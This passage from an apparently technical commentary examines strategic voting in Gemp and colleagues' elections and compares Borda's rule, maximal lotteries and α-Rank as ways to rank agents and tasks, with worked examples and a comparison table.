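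In one election, a participant called Koala gave a high willingness score and won against Lion, despite having ranked themselves third. If Koala had stepped aside, the candidates would have been Lion and Chicken, with one vote each, and Koala would have got their first or second choice. This was a mistake regardless of the voting rule, because stepping aside gives a better result under every utility function that fits Koala's ranking.

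The same analysis flagged Chicken, who could have forced a coin flip between Chicken and Lion. Chicken ranked one of these outcomes above Koala's victory and the other below it. Gemp and colleagues call this a false alarm because the coin flip and Koala's victory have the same value, but that is true only if the three outcomes are evenly spaced in value to Chicken. Whether Chicken would have gained depends on the strength of its preferences, which the ranking doesn't contain.

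In another election, all four participants played best responses. Bear, Rabbit, Dog and Frog gave willingness scores of 5, 8, 3 and 6, and Rabbit won, which was Bear's favorite outcome. Bear would have gotten the same outcome with any willingness score of 6 or less and Rabbit ranked above Frog, or with any higher score and any ranking. So 45 of Bear's 66 actions were best responses, and a random choice would have been one 68% of the time.

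The overall figure of 30% is therefore hard to interpret. If participants' mistakes were independent, each would have played a best response about 74% of the time, which is not much better than random choice in Bear's position. Gemp and colleagues do not compare their result with random play.

They also used standard software to compute an equilibrium of the same election under Borda's rule. In this equilibrium, Rabbit steps aside for fear of losing to Frog, even though Rabbit would beat any of the others in a head-to-head vote, and Bear wins more than 99% of 10,000 simulated elections. The difference from the actual election need not come from the voting rule, because such a game can have several equilibria and the software finds only one. In the actual election, Bear was already certain to get their favorite outcome, so Bear's choice would be a best response under Borda's rule too.

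### The same rankings in α-Rank

α-Rank at infinite α needs the same rankings of each player's own actions. It never has to compare actions against a mixture, because the states in the Markov chain of Omidshafiei and colleagues are all pure profiles. In the game with agents and tasks, improving moves connect all six profiles, so they form a single sink component. Balancing the flows gives (A,X), (A,Y), (B,X), (B,Y), (C,X) and (C,Y) shares of 6, 7, 4, 8, 2 and 1 out of 28. The three methods compare as follows:

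| Method | A | B | C | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| α-Rank at infinite α | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Like D in the four-agent tournament, C gets a positive score under α-Rank, because a population of B-players on task X may try C before A.

All three methods assume something beyond the rankings. α-Rank assumes that every kind of mutant appears equally often, and the voting methods assume a way of weighing one ballot against another. This weighing makes maximal lotteries sensitive to the exact mix of ballots, so the lottery can change even if every pairwise majority keeps its direction. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows this sensitivity for groups of voters. In rock-paper-scissors, this sensitivity lets the best response vary gradually with the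 opponent's mix.

In Battle of the Sexes, the voting methods have the advantage of not depending on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying player 1's utilities by ten moves all of α-Rank's weight to the movies at large α, but it changes none of the ballots. The context-ordinal equilibria therefore stay the same: both at the opera, both at the movies, or each player choosing by a fair coin flip. However, the concept doesn't select among these three.
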